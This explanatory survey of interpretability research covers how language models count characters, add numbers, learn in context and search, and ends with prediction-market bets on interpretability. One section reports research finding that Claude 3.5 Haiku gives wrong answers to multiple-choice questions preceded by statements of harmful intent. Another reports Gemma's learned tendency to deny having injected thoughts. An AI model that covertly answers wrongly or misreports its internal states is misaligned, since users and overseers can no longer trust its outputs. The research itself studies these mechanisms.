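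The model decides whether to break the line by comparing the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, these two quantities vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Such a boundary predicted line breaks in real data with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

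Counting the characters since the last line break was the most complicated part. Five attention heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the break, at about four characters per token, and correct it for unusually long or short tokens. Each head specialises in a different distance from the line break. Their sum accounts for 93% of the variance in the count, and adding heads in the next layer raises this to 97%.

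Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the model. Deleting the directions that hold the count greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the count of 42 with other counts in only six dimensions changed whether Haiku started a new line. Replacing the number of characters remaining also had this effect.

The researchers also used this account to cause an error. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. Pairs that drew away more attention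 tended to disrupt the prediction more.

This evidence supports the claim that the researchers identified an algorithm, because they found the intermediate values and the rules connecting them, and changing those values had the expected results. But they didn't study how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles uncertain counts and documents whose width changes. They also think their account of the final decision is incomplete for words of several tokens.

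The researchers first used only probes and patching, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they hadn't expected the model to store the line width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the features and attribution graphs.

It isn't clear how widely models use this kind of curve. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in three open models, using tasks such as tracking bracket depth and indentation. They found similar curves when the model could get the quantity from the token itself, but more complicated or incoherent representations when it had to combine information from several positions or work out the meaning of the text.

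### Wrong answers under harmful framing

Attention patterns were also central to a study of why Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem dangerous. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

With the harmful statement present, the attention heads that normally pick out the right answer in Haiku, much like the correct letter heads in Chinchilla, often attended to the wrong one. This doesn't fit the explanation that the model selected the right answer and a later layer reversed it. The statement also doesn't seem to have changed which answer the model represented as correct, since a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right answer for 93% of the questions.

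The researchers concluded that something was interfering with the heads. They identified a feature that is usually active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering this one feature down restored accuracy to 93%. They got the same result by changing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

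This "refuse and redirect" feature lowers attention to text that activates features for detecting harm. In a typical answer-selecting head, its interaction with those harm features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. It hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so it does little to cancel that feature's effect.

This account doesn't explain everything. If a harm feature on the right answer keeps the heads from attending to it, suppressing that feature should raise accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Making the wrong answer seem more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm across many features and layers. Some of the interactions also involved error terms that they couldn't interpret.

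The researchers therefore have strong evidence of where the interference happens and a partial circuit for it, and they describe this work as preliminary. The base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether the later training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

### Reading intermediate steps with the Jacobian lens

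In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. It introduces a different method, the Jacobian lens, which takes the activity at some point in the model and lists the words that this activity makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

To build the lens for layer $l$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream there would change the final layer, at the same position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

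$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_l$, then by the matrix the model uses to score its output, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts matters because an activation may lead to a word on one prompt without representing that word in general.

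On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. Each word in the lens corresponds to a direction in the activations, and when the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

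The "ant" direction might have worked only because it also partly encodes "6". To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate word (the animal) with swapping the answer (the number of legs). The intermediate swap took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it works out the number of legs.

In Opus 4.5, the lens also revealed the steps in a longer calculation, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7". It showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, and activation patching confirmed the order. This is evidence of the order in which the model computes these values, but not of how it adds 4 and 17.

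The researchers compare the contents of the lens to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a shared store of information that many processes in the brain can use. The contents account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and a lot of computation happens without them. To show this, the researchers returned to counting characters. They gave Sonnet passages with a fixed line width and replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties, using the lens directions. One passage gave these results:

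| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Starts a new line at about the right place | No change |
| State the character count | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | F | S |

While the model was simply continuing the text, the lens showed no numbers. A researcher who relied on the lens would have missed the line-breaking algorithm. Deleting the strongest lens directions also affected some tasks much more than others. With the most extensive deletion, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while accuracy in judging whether a text was positive or negative barely changed.

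The lens supports claims about which intermediate values a model represents and uses, but it doesn't identify the attention heads and neurons that compute one value from another. It also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Swaps between small numbers often failed, perhaps because the model stores these numbers in a form the lens doesn't capture.

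Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to certain positions that distort the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, builds a separate lens for each group, and learns a weight for each. This version recovered intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

### How Gemma detects an injected concept

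Researchers found in 2025 that Claude models can sometimes detect when someone has added a concept, such as "bread", to their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the circuit responsible in Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. The researchers added the direction for one of 500 concepts to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At one of the strengths they tried, Gemma detected 10.8% of the injections and never reported an injection when nothing had been added.

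A single direction that pushes Gemma towards saying "yes" can't explain all of its reports of injected concepts. If adding such a direction produced a "yes", adding its opposite shouldn't. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and added the difference between the two concepts to the model, once in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times.

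The circuit has two stages. By default, "gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "no". When an injection disturbs the activations, "evidence carrier" features a few layers after the injection point become active and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress a common set of gates.

The base model lacks this circuit and produced reports of an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injections appeared when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false reports in 7.3% of trials. Its low original rate therefore seems to come partly from a learned tendency to deny having thoughts.

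This is a fairly detailed claim about the circuit Gemma uses to detect an artificial disturbance. It doesn't follow that Gemma can accurately describe the steps it takes to solve an ordinary problem. The circuit also explains only part of Gemma's report, because naming the injected concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which the researchers examined less closely.

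## How have disputes over particular algorithms turned out?

Researchers have disagreed most about addition. In 2024 and 2025, four teams each published a different account of how language models add two numbers. Three of the teams studied the same model, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so the choice of model can't explain all the differences. Later work suggests that the accounts mostly describe the same method at different levels of detail, but researchers still dispute its central step.

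### Waves that peak at the answer

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) mainly studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of new sums right. They applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer.

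They then did the same with what each layer adds to the stream. For 15 + 93 = 108, some layers raised the scores of all the numbers near 108. Others raised scores in a repeating pattern, such as one MLP layer that favored every even number. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with much longer ones. A long wave has a broad peak near the answer, and a wave of period 2 peaks at every second number. In this example, the five largest waves together were enough to give 108 the highest score.

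To test whether the model needs these waves, the researchers filtered them out and measured its accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors are consistent with this explanation. Without long waves from the MLP layers, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves from the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

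The short waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. When the researchers trained the same network on addition alone, it had no short waves, and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small got 54% of sums right when trained from scratch, and 100% when the researchers gave it the number vectors of a pretrained model.

The evidence for other models is weaker. GPT-J and a smaller model, Phi-2, had similar waves when prompted with four worked examples. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers had only the wrong answers, which were all off by a multiple of 10. A dropped carry also produces such errors, so they don't identify the method.

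### Thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide without extra training. Their circuit for Llama 3 8B reproduced 96% of the model's performance. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

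Each neuron seemed to follow a narrow rule. For example, one neuron is active for 226 − 68 = 158 because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to a property of a single number, such as whether the first one is even. The researchers listed types of rule by hand, and a program assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped enough with those that fit the rule. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

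Removing all the neurons for one rule did more damage to the prompts that the rule covers than to others. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. It did not fall to zero, partly because several rules support each answer. Removing just 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero when the researchers chose the neurons separately for each prompt. This held at every stage of training they checked.

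They also looked at why Llama 3 8B makes mistakes, having guessed that too few rules might apply to the prompts it gets wrong. In fact, more neurons applied to those prompts than to the ones it gets right, but together those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers, and that periodic features are only part of the mechanism. They acknowledge that people chose the types of heuristic, which may not be the ones the model uses. Their disagreement with other teams is also partly about the meaning of "algorithm". They use the word for a procedure that works for any numbers, like column addition. A fixed set of heuristics whose contributions the model adds up is also an algorithm in the textbook sense, though an untidy one that may fail outside a certain range.

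### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the opposite claim about nearly the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number $a$ on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

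$$\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\Big]\quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

This takes nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. To test the helix, the researchers patched the best-fitting point on it into GPT-J in place of the real activations. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of them. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

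Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by rotating, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. To add 36 and 59, a model would add their angles on circles of different periods. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, each unit is only 3.6°. The sum is at 342°, the position of 95, but a small error could turn it into 94 or 96. The period-10 circle prevents this by determining the last digit.

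In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into scores. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the prompts right. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted wave formulas, the model kept about three-quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs.

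The researchers suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities behind the Clock to get from the two numbers' helices to the helix for their sum, but they couldn't isolate that computation. The Pizza algorithm also starts and ends with points on circles, so the evidence supports the helices more strongly than the Clock's rotation. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

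### Two paths in Claude

The fourth account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only production model of the group whose internals researchers examined. Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how it adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. On one, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to "the sum is near 92". On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95. (This is the method that Haiku misdescribed as carrying the 1.)

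Anthropic's researchers call the last-digit features a lookup table, because the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside written sums, such as when Haiku has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year is 1995, which is 1959 (the year before the journal was founded) plus 36. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model also uses these features for the last digit in ordinary text.

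### Where the accounts agree

All four accounts separate the rough size of the answer from its exact remainder after division by small numbers.

| Account | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Long waves | Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons for a range, such as 150 to 180 | Neurons for remainders, such as even numbers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | The line and the circle of period 100 | Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 |
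| Ameisen and colleagues | "The sum is near 92" | "6 + 9 ends in 5" |

A period of 2 distinguishes odd answers from even ones, and a period of 5 gives the answer's remainder after division by 5. An odd multiple of 5 always ends in 5, so the two periods determine the last digit of 95.

The accounts do contradict each other about which parts of the model do the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues credited attention layers with most of the remainder calculation, whereas Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both credited MLP layers. The extra training of GPT-2-XL might explain this, and so might the measurements. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found five attention heads that take the finished sum from earlier MLP layers and pass it to the output. A researcher who looked only at what each layer adds to the final scores could easily conclude that such heads had done the arithmetic.

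The more important disagreement is over how the model gets the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers. It might rotate a point on a circle, look up the pair of digits in a table, or combine many overlapping rules. Haiku's attribution graph can't show which method it uses, because a transcoder's separate features could make a smooth rotation look like a table. Ten such features similarly covered the curve that represents Haiku's character count.

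### How Llama adds six months to August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) brought several of the accounts together in a single model by studying how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months on a circle, which suggested that the model might answer by moving around this circle, as small networks do in modular addition.

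That guess was wrong. To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model holds the result, then swapped results between prompts. When they inserted the result of "6+8=" into any question about months, Llama usually answered "February". When they inserted the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it usually answered 14 or, for unclear reasons, 114, and never a month. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both end up as September.

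Llama often fails on questions like "twenty months after October". But in 63% of the swaps from months questions it had answered wrongly, it had worked out the right sum (30 in this example). In those cases it apparently went wrong when converting that sum into a month.

The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of the total there. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24% when they removed these 28 neurons, but only to 86% when they removed all the others in that MLP. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period. Each neuron contributes an arrow on its circle, and together the arrows point to the sum.

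Two of the rival accounts can both correctly describe the same neuron. Llama's MLP neurons multiply two signals. In questions about hours, one neuron's first signal responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call that a heuristic. The neuron also contributes a vector on the circle of period 5, as expected under the Fourier and helix accounts.

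This is the best evidence so far that the "heuristics" and "trigonometry" camps were describing the same mechanism. But it comes from one model, and the researchers didn't analyse how Llama converts the sum back into a month. They could steer its answers through the circles only by making the signals ten times as strong as usual, which suggests that the circles may not fully control the answer. They also think they missed some neurons with long periods.

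*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) examined five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models used similar circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit for merely spelling out the same expression. This is consistent with shared machinery for arithmetic, but it shows only where the calculation happens.

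Researchers' opinions have only partly changed. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified understanding of arithmetic as an open problem. That October, *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* still cited Nikankin and colleagues among those arguing that pretrained models don't learn arithmetic algorithms at all.

### Does the model carry?

None of the four accounts includes a carried 1, but other studies have reported signs of carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. It cites reports of attention heads that route carries, and of separate column sums and carries, in models with about 7 billion parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and showed that intervening on a group could selectively change one digit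 of the answer. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reports that these groups exist even in some models that treat a three-digit number as a single token.

The length of the numbers probably explains part of the conflict. When the answer is a single token, the model needs only an estimate and an exact last digit. When the answer spans several tokens, the model outputs the leading digits first, so it must compute in advance whether the later columns will produce a carry.

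Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one digit ahead when adding numbers. In 147 + 255, for example, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens add up to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the units. The units add up to 12, which makes the answer 402, but a model that looks only one digit ahead doesn't take them into account when it produces the first digit. This method usually works for two numbers, because only 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, but it fails much more often when there are more numbers to add.

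*Close enough?* describes another explanation, by Wen and colleagues, in which the model holds the carry as a continuous quantity. On this account, noise occasionally pushes the quantity over a boundary in sums of around ten digits, and a digit comes out wrong by one. This mechanism would differ from both carrying an exact 1 and applying a collection of unrelated rules.

Small models can learn to carry explicitly. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, a small transformer trained on multiplication learned to represent the carry into each digit when spaces separated the digits of the answer, and it stored each carry at a space. According to the paper, this is consistent with the findings on large models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically. But even a model built for addition can use a flawed method. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through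 the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes an earlier one-layer transformer that added five-digit numbers but failed on rare cases such as 77778 + 22222, where one carry sets off several more.

### Experiments that would separate the remaining accounts

Suppose turning down a signal in a model changes its answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 85. The signal could be the carried 1 or part of a rough estimate. A researcher can tell which by turning down the same signal on 31 + 52 = 83, which has no carry. The answer should stay at 83 if the signal is the carry, and drop to 73 if it is part of an estimate.

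Finding out how the model combines the last digits requires a different measurement. In Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher could record the arrow that the layer-18 MLP writes on the circle of period 10 for each of the 100 pairs of last digits. Any successful method of combining the digits must point the arrow in roughly the right direction, so the arrow's length is more informative than its direction.

| Method | Length of the arrow | Effect of removing one neuron |
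|---|---|---|
| Rotation (the Clock) | The same for every pair | Errors spread over many pairs in a regular pattern |
| Averaging (the Pizza) | Shrinks to nothing when the digits differ by 5 | Errors spread over many pairs in a regular pattern |
| Table of digit pairs | No regular pattern needed | Errors only on the pairs that used that entry |

Feucht and colleagues found only 28 neurons for all six periods in this layer, too few to have one for each pair of last digits. But some of the neurons look like entries in much smaller tables. One of the two neurons for odd and even sums is active when an even number and an odd number are added, and the other only when both are even. Removing these two neurons shifted probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which are odd if the right answer is even and even if it is odd. The model may therefore use a small table for each period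 and combine the results on circles. In ordinary sums, however, all 28 neurons respond to a mixture of both numbers, which makes them harder to read as table entries. Feucht and colleagues don't report the lengths of the arrows for each pair.

### Do models run gradient descent on the examples in a prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", it continues with "Lima". In 2022 two teams proposed that a transformer does this by using gradient descent to train a small model on the examples within the forward pass. Gradient descent, which developers also use to train the transformer itself, repeatedly adjusts weights in the direction that reduces the error.

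Von Oswald and colleagues gave the simplest version in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to find a weight $W$ such that $y = Wx$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on the squared error leads to this prediction for a new input $x$:

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

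The formula is a weighted sum of the $y_i$, and an attention head also computes a weighted sum of values from earlier positions. Without the usual step that turns its weights into proportions, the head can compute this formula exactly.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the prediction is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The right answer is 6, since each $y$ is twice its $x$. A second layer can take a second step, which brings the prediction to 4.5, and further layers bring it closer to 6.

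Von Oswald and colleagues then trained transformers with this simplified attention on many such problems. The trained one-layer networks made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), Akyürek and colleagues studied transformers trained on similar problems. These networks' predictions resembled either gradient descent or one of two standard formulas that solve the problem directly, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data.

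Dai and colleagues extended the claim to GPT-style language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022). They reported that examples in a prompt changed a model's activity in ways similar to training on those examples.

In *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected that the main evidence came from a very different setting. Researchers had chosen the weights by hand or trained the networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas a language model acquires this ability from ordinary text. The hand-chosen weights also didn't resemble those of real language models. In LLaMA-7B, Shen and colleagues found that putting examples in the prompt changed the model's predictions differently from training on them by gradient descent. The order of the examples also affected the two processes differently. In the formula above,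 for instance, order makes no difference because the examples are added together.

Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones, which can't learn from examples at all. The untrained models did about as well on the kind of similarity scores that Dai and colleagues had used, which weakens those scores as evidence for the equivalence.

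Later work moved away from plain gradient descent as the explanation, even for artificial regression problems. Fu and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions at successive layers of a transformer matched a faster procedure, Newton's method, with each middle layer corresponding to about three steps. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), Vladymyrov, von Oswald and others proved that each layer of a transformer with simplified attention performs a variant of gradient descent. When they trained such networks on data with varying amounts of noise, the networks learned an optimisation method that the researchers considered new. The method keeps some momentum from earlier steps and adjusts to the noise, and it matched or beat many reasonable alternatives. This is a rare case in which researchers extracted an unfamiliar algorithm from a trained network, but the network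 was far simpler than a language model.

A transformer can be trained to learn from examples without learning an optimisation method. The small network that Todd and colleagues trained on equations between letters mostly learned discrete rules. When it couldn't copy an answer, one of its main strategies was to use earlier equations to rule out letters. Its success on such problems rose abruptly during training. Language models store facts about numbers in the numbers' token vectors, but this network couldn't do the same for letters because they had no fixed meaning.

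Researchers have found more direct evidence for a different mechanism in language models. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) showed that a few attention heads carry a compact vector representing the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding that vector to an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. These findings show where a model represents the task, but not how it works out the task from the examples.

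The original proofs that a transformer can implement the algorithm still hold, but the case that ordinary language models do so weakened once researchers tested those models directly and compared them with untrained ones.

### Do models search step by step?

The third case is much less developed. In their 2025 position paper calling for research on algorithms, Eberle and colleagues tested whether a language model uses a textbook search procedure to find its way through a set of connected rooms. Two such procedures are breadth-first search, which checks all the rooms one step away before going further, and depth-first search, which follows one route to its end, then goes back and tries another.

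The researchers described a small tree of rooms to the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and asked whether a given path was valid. They assumed that each layer might carry out one step of the search. At each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, they took the two rooms whose representations were most alike and treated them as the model's current step. They compared this sequence with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could have visited the rooms. On average, only 18% of the steps matched for breadth-first search and 24% for depth-first search, even though the matching steps didn't have to be in adjacent layers. The larger model's sequence didn't closely match either procedure.

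The model distinguished the correct path from the incorrect one. The last position attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and favored the incorrect path in only three. Attention to the goal peaked at layers 13 and 14, and attention shifted to the correct response at around layer 19. Eberle and colleagues suggest that attention builds up gradually along the path to the goal, without an exhaustive search.

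This result counts against one way of running the two procedures, in which each layer performs one step and the current step shows up as a similarity between rooms. A model could instead perform several steps in one layer or store its progress in another form. From about the fourth layer on, the similarities between rooms changed smoothly, with no clear steps to match to an algorithm. The researchers also didn't swap any of the supposed search states between prompts, the method that revealed Llama's intermediate sum of 14 in the months questions. A similar swap could show whether the model keeps track of a current room or a list of rooms still to visit, and finding either would be much stronger evidence of a search procedure.

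## Can bets, prizes and commissioned studies settle disagreements?

In most of these disputes, each team chose its own model, task and tests, so a critic could always ask for different ones. A bet or a contest makes people commit to a test before they know the result. Both have a short history in interpretability, and in several cases the judge had to decide afterwards what the question meant.

### Yudkowsky's bet

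The best-known bet is *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, created it. Traders bet on whether anyone will by then have found a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He chose 2006 to mark roughly the time before deep learning took off. The price of a YES share is the traders' estimate of the probability.

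Yudkowsky had in mind a study that found where GPT-J stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France. The researchers could edit the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. He objected that early AI programmers could have written the edited fact as `in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome)`. The edited model could also give directions to the tower from Berlin, and the study didn't explain how it did that.

His exclusions follow from this objection. These don't count, even if someone finds them inside a language model:

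- facts stored as symbols, or places stored as map coordinates, which video games used long before 2006;
- statistical methods such as linear regression, or classifying something by its most similar known examples;
- learning algorithms that neuroscientists or AI researchers had described by 2006.

None of these methods was enough to invent a funny joke or hold a realistic conversation. Language models can do both, so Yudkowsky infers that they contain something else. He expects that nobody will have decoded any of it by the deadline. A discovery by an AI system counts, as long as people can understand the result.

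Yudkowsky is also the judge. He sold all his NO shares "to avoid any appearance of conflict of interest", so he no longer has play money at stake. He still has a stake in being right, because the market's description includes his prediction.

In January 2025, Yudkowsky's market stood at 34%. It later fell to 26%, then to 20% by November and 11% by mid-December, a year before the deadline. If a discovery had been equally likely in every month, the price would have fallen to about 20% by mid-December just because less time remained. The rest of the fall needs another explanation, such as disappointment with the year's results. About 800 people had traded, but the price was still easy to move. One purchase for 3,000 mana, Manifold's currency, raised it from 32% to 35%.

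### Would any known result count?

Traders proposed several candidates in the comments on Yudkowsky's market, including a study of how models keep track of which details belong to which person. If a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the model attaches matching "binding" vectors to Alice and Paris, and a different pair to Bob and Rome. Another trader replied that older programs already did this with expressions like lives(Alice, Paris).

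The table applies the wording to this and other candidates, including Haiku's method of counting characters.

| Candidate | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Binding vectors | They lie in a continuous space, and vectors that are close together are harder for the model to tell apart | Symbolic programs could bind names to places, and Paul Smolensky proposed binding with vectors in 1990 |
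| The optimisation method found in simplified transformers | The researchers considered it new | The networks solved regression problems and weren't language models |
| Word meanings represented by relations between words | They work remarkably well | Researchers were already deriving word vectors from text in the 1990s |
| Scaling laws | They were new and surprising | They relate a model's performance to its size and training, and aren't a pattern inside it |
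| Haiku's character count | It compares two numbers by rotating one curve towards another | Programs could break lines long before 2006, and neuroscientists knew of cells that each respond to a range of positions |

On a strict reading, none of them qualifies. But for the binding vectors and the character count, the verdict depends heavily on the level of description. In both cases the model does something old, though the exact form may be new, and the wording lets Yudkowsky decide which matters.

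Victor Levoso, by his own account the top YES bettor, asked for the simplest behaviour whose full explanation would settle the market. Yudkowsky answered, "Being able to talk like a person." Researchers could hardly explain that in a few months, and Levoso asked for something narrower. In an earlier comment, he had suggested explaining jokes, which older programs couldn't easily do but which is specific enough to study piece by piece. He had also argued that the criterion would be flawed if researchers fully understood language models and the market still didn't resolve YES.

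Another trader wondered what would happen if everything in a language model turned out to be made of a dozen familiar parts. The answer would then depend on whether a new arrangement of those parts counts as new.

Yudkowsky's market is therefore a poor measure of whether researchers can identify algorithms, because it rewards novelty. Suppose someone proved exactly how a frontier model adds, and the method was rotation on a set of circles. That would be a major advance, but the market wouldn't resolve YES, because the mathematics is centuries old. It would resolve YES if someone found a single unfamiliar pattern in one small language model, even if everything else about language models remained unexplained.

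### Bets with clearer criteria

A bet that anyone can settle by counting may measure the wrong thing. In December 2022 Neel Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14%, because a shared document listed existing work on 29 of them. Twelve of those were already listed when the market opened. Nobody disputed the result, but having some existing work on a problem is much weaker than having a solution. A solved problem also wouldn't have counted unless someone had added it to the document.

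Manifold's *Will researchers extract a novel program from the weights of an LLM* is more directly about algorithms. To resolve yes, it required a technique, by the end of 2025, that could translate some algorithm in the weights of a language model with more than 50 billion parameters into a language such as C or Python. In June 2026, Accrue's *Nevin Wetherill*, a page that tracks the creator's markets, listed it as closed at 23% but not resolved. Only 13 people had traded, so the price is weak evidence.

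Researchers can do something similar with small networks. Bakalova (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, describes rewriting small transformers as readable programs in D-RASP, a language whose operations imitate a transformer's. The transformers had learned simple tasks and could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. They were far smaller than a 50-billion-parameter model, but an extracted program suits a bet because a judge can run it and compare its outputs with the network's.

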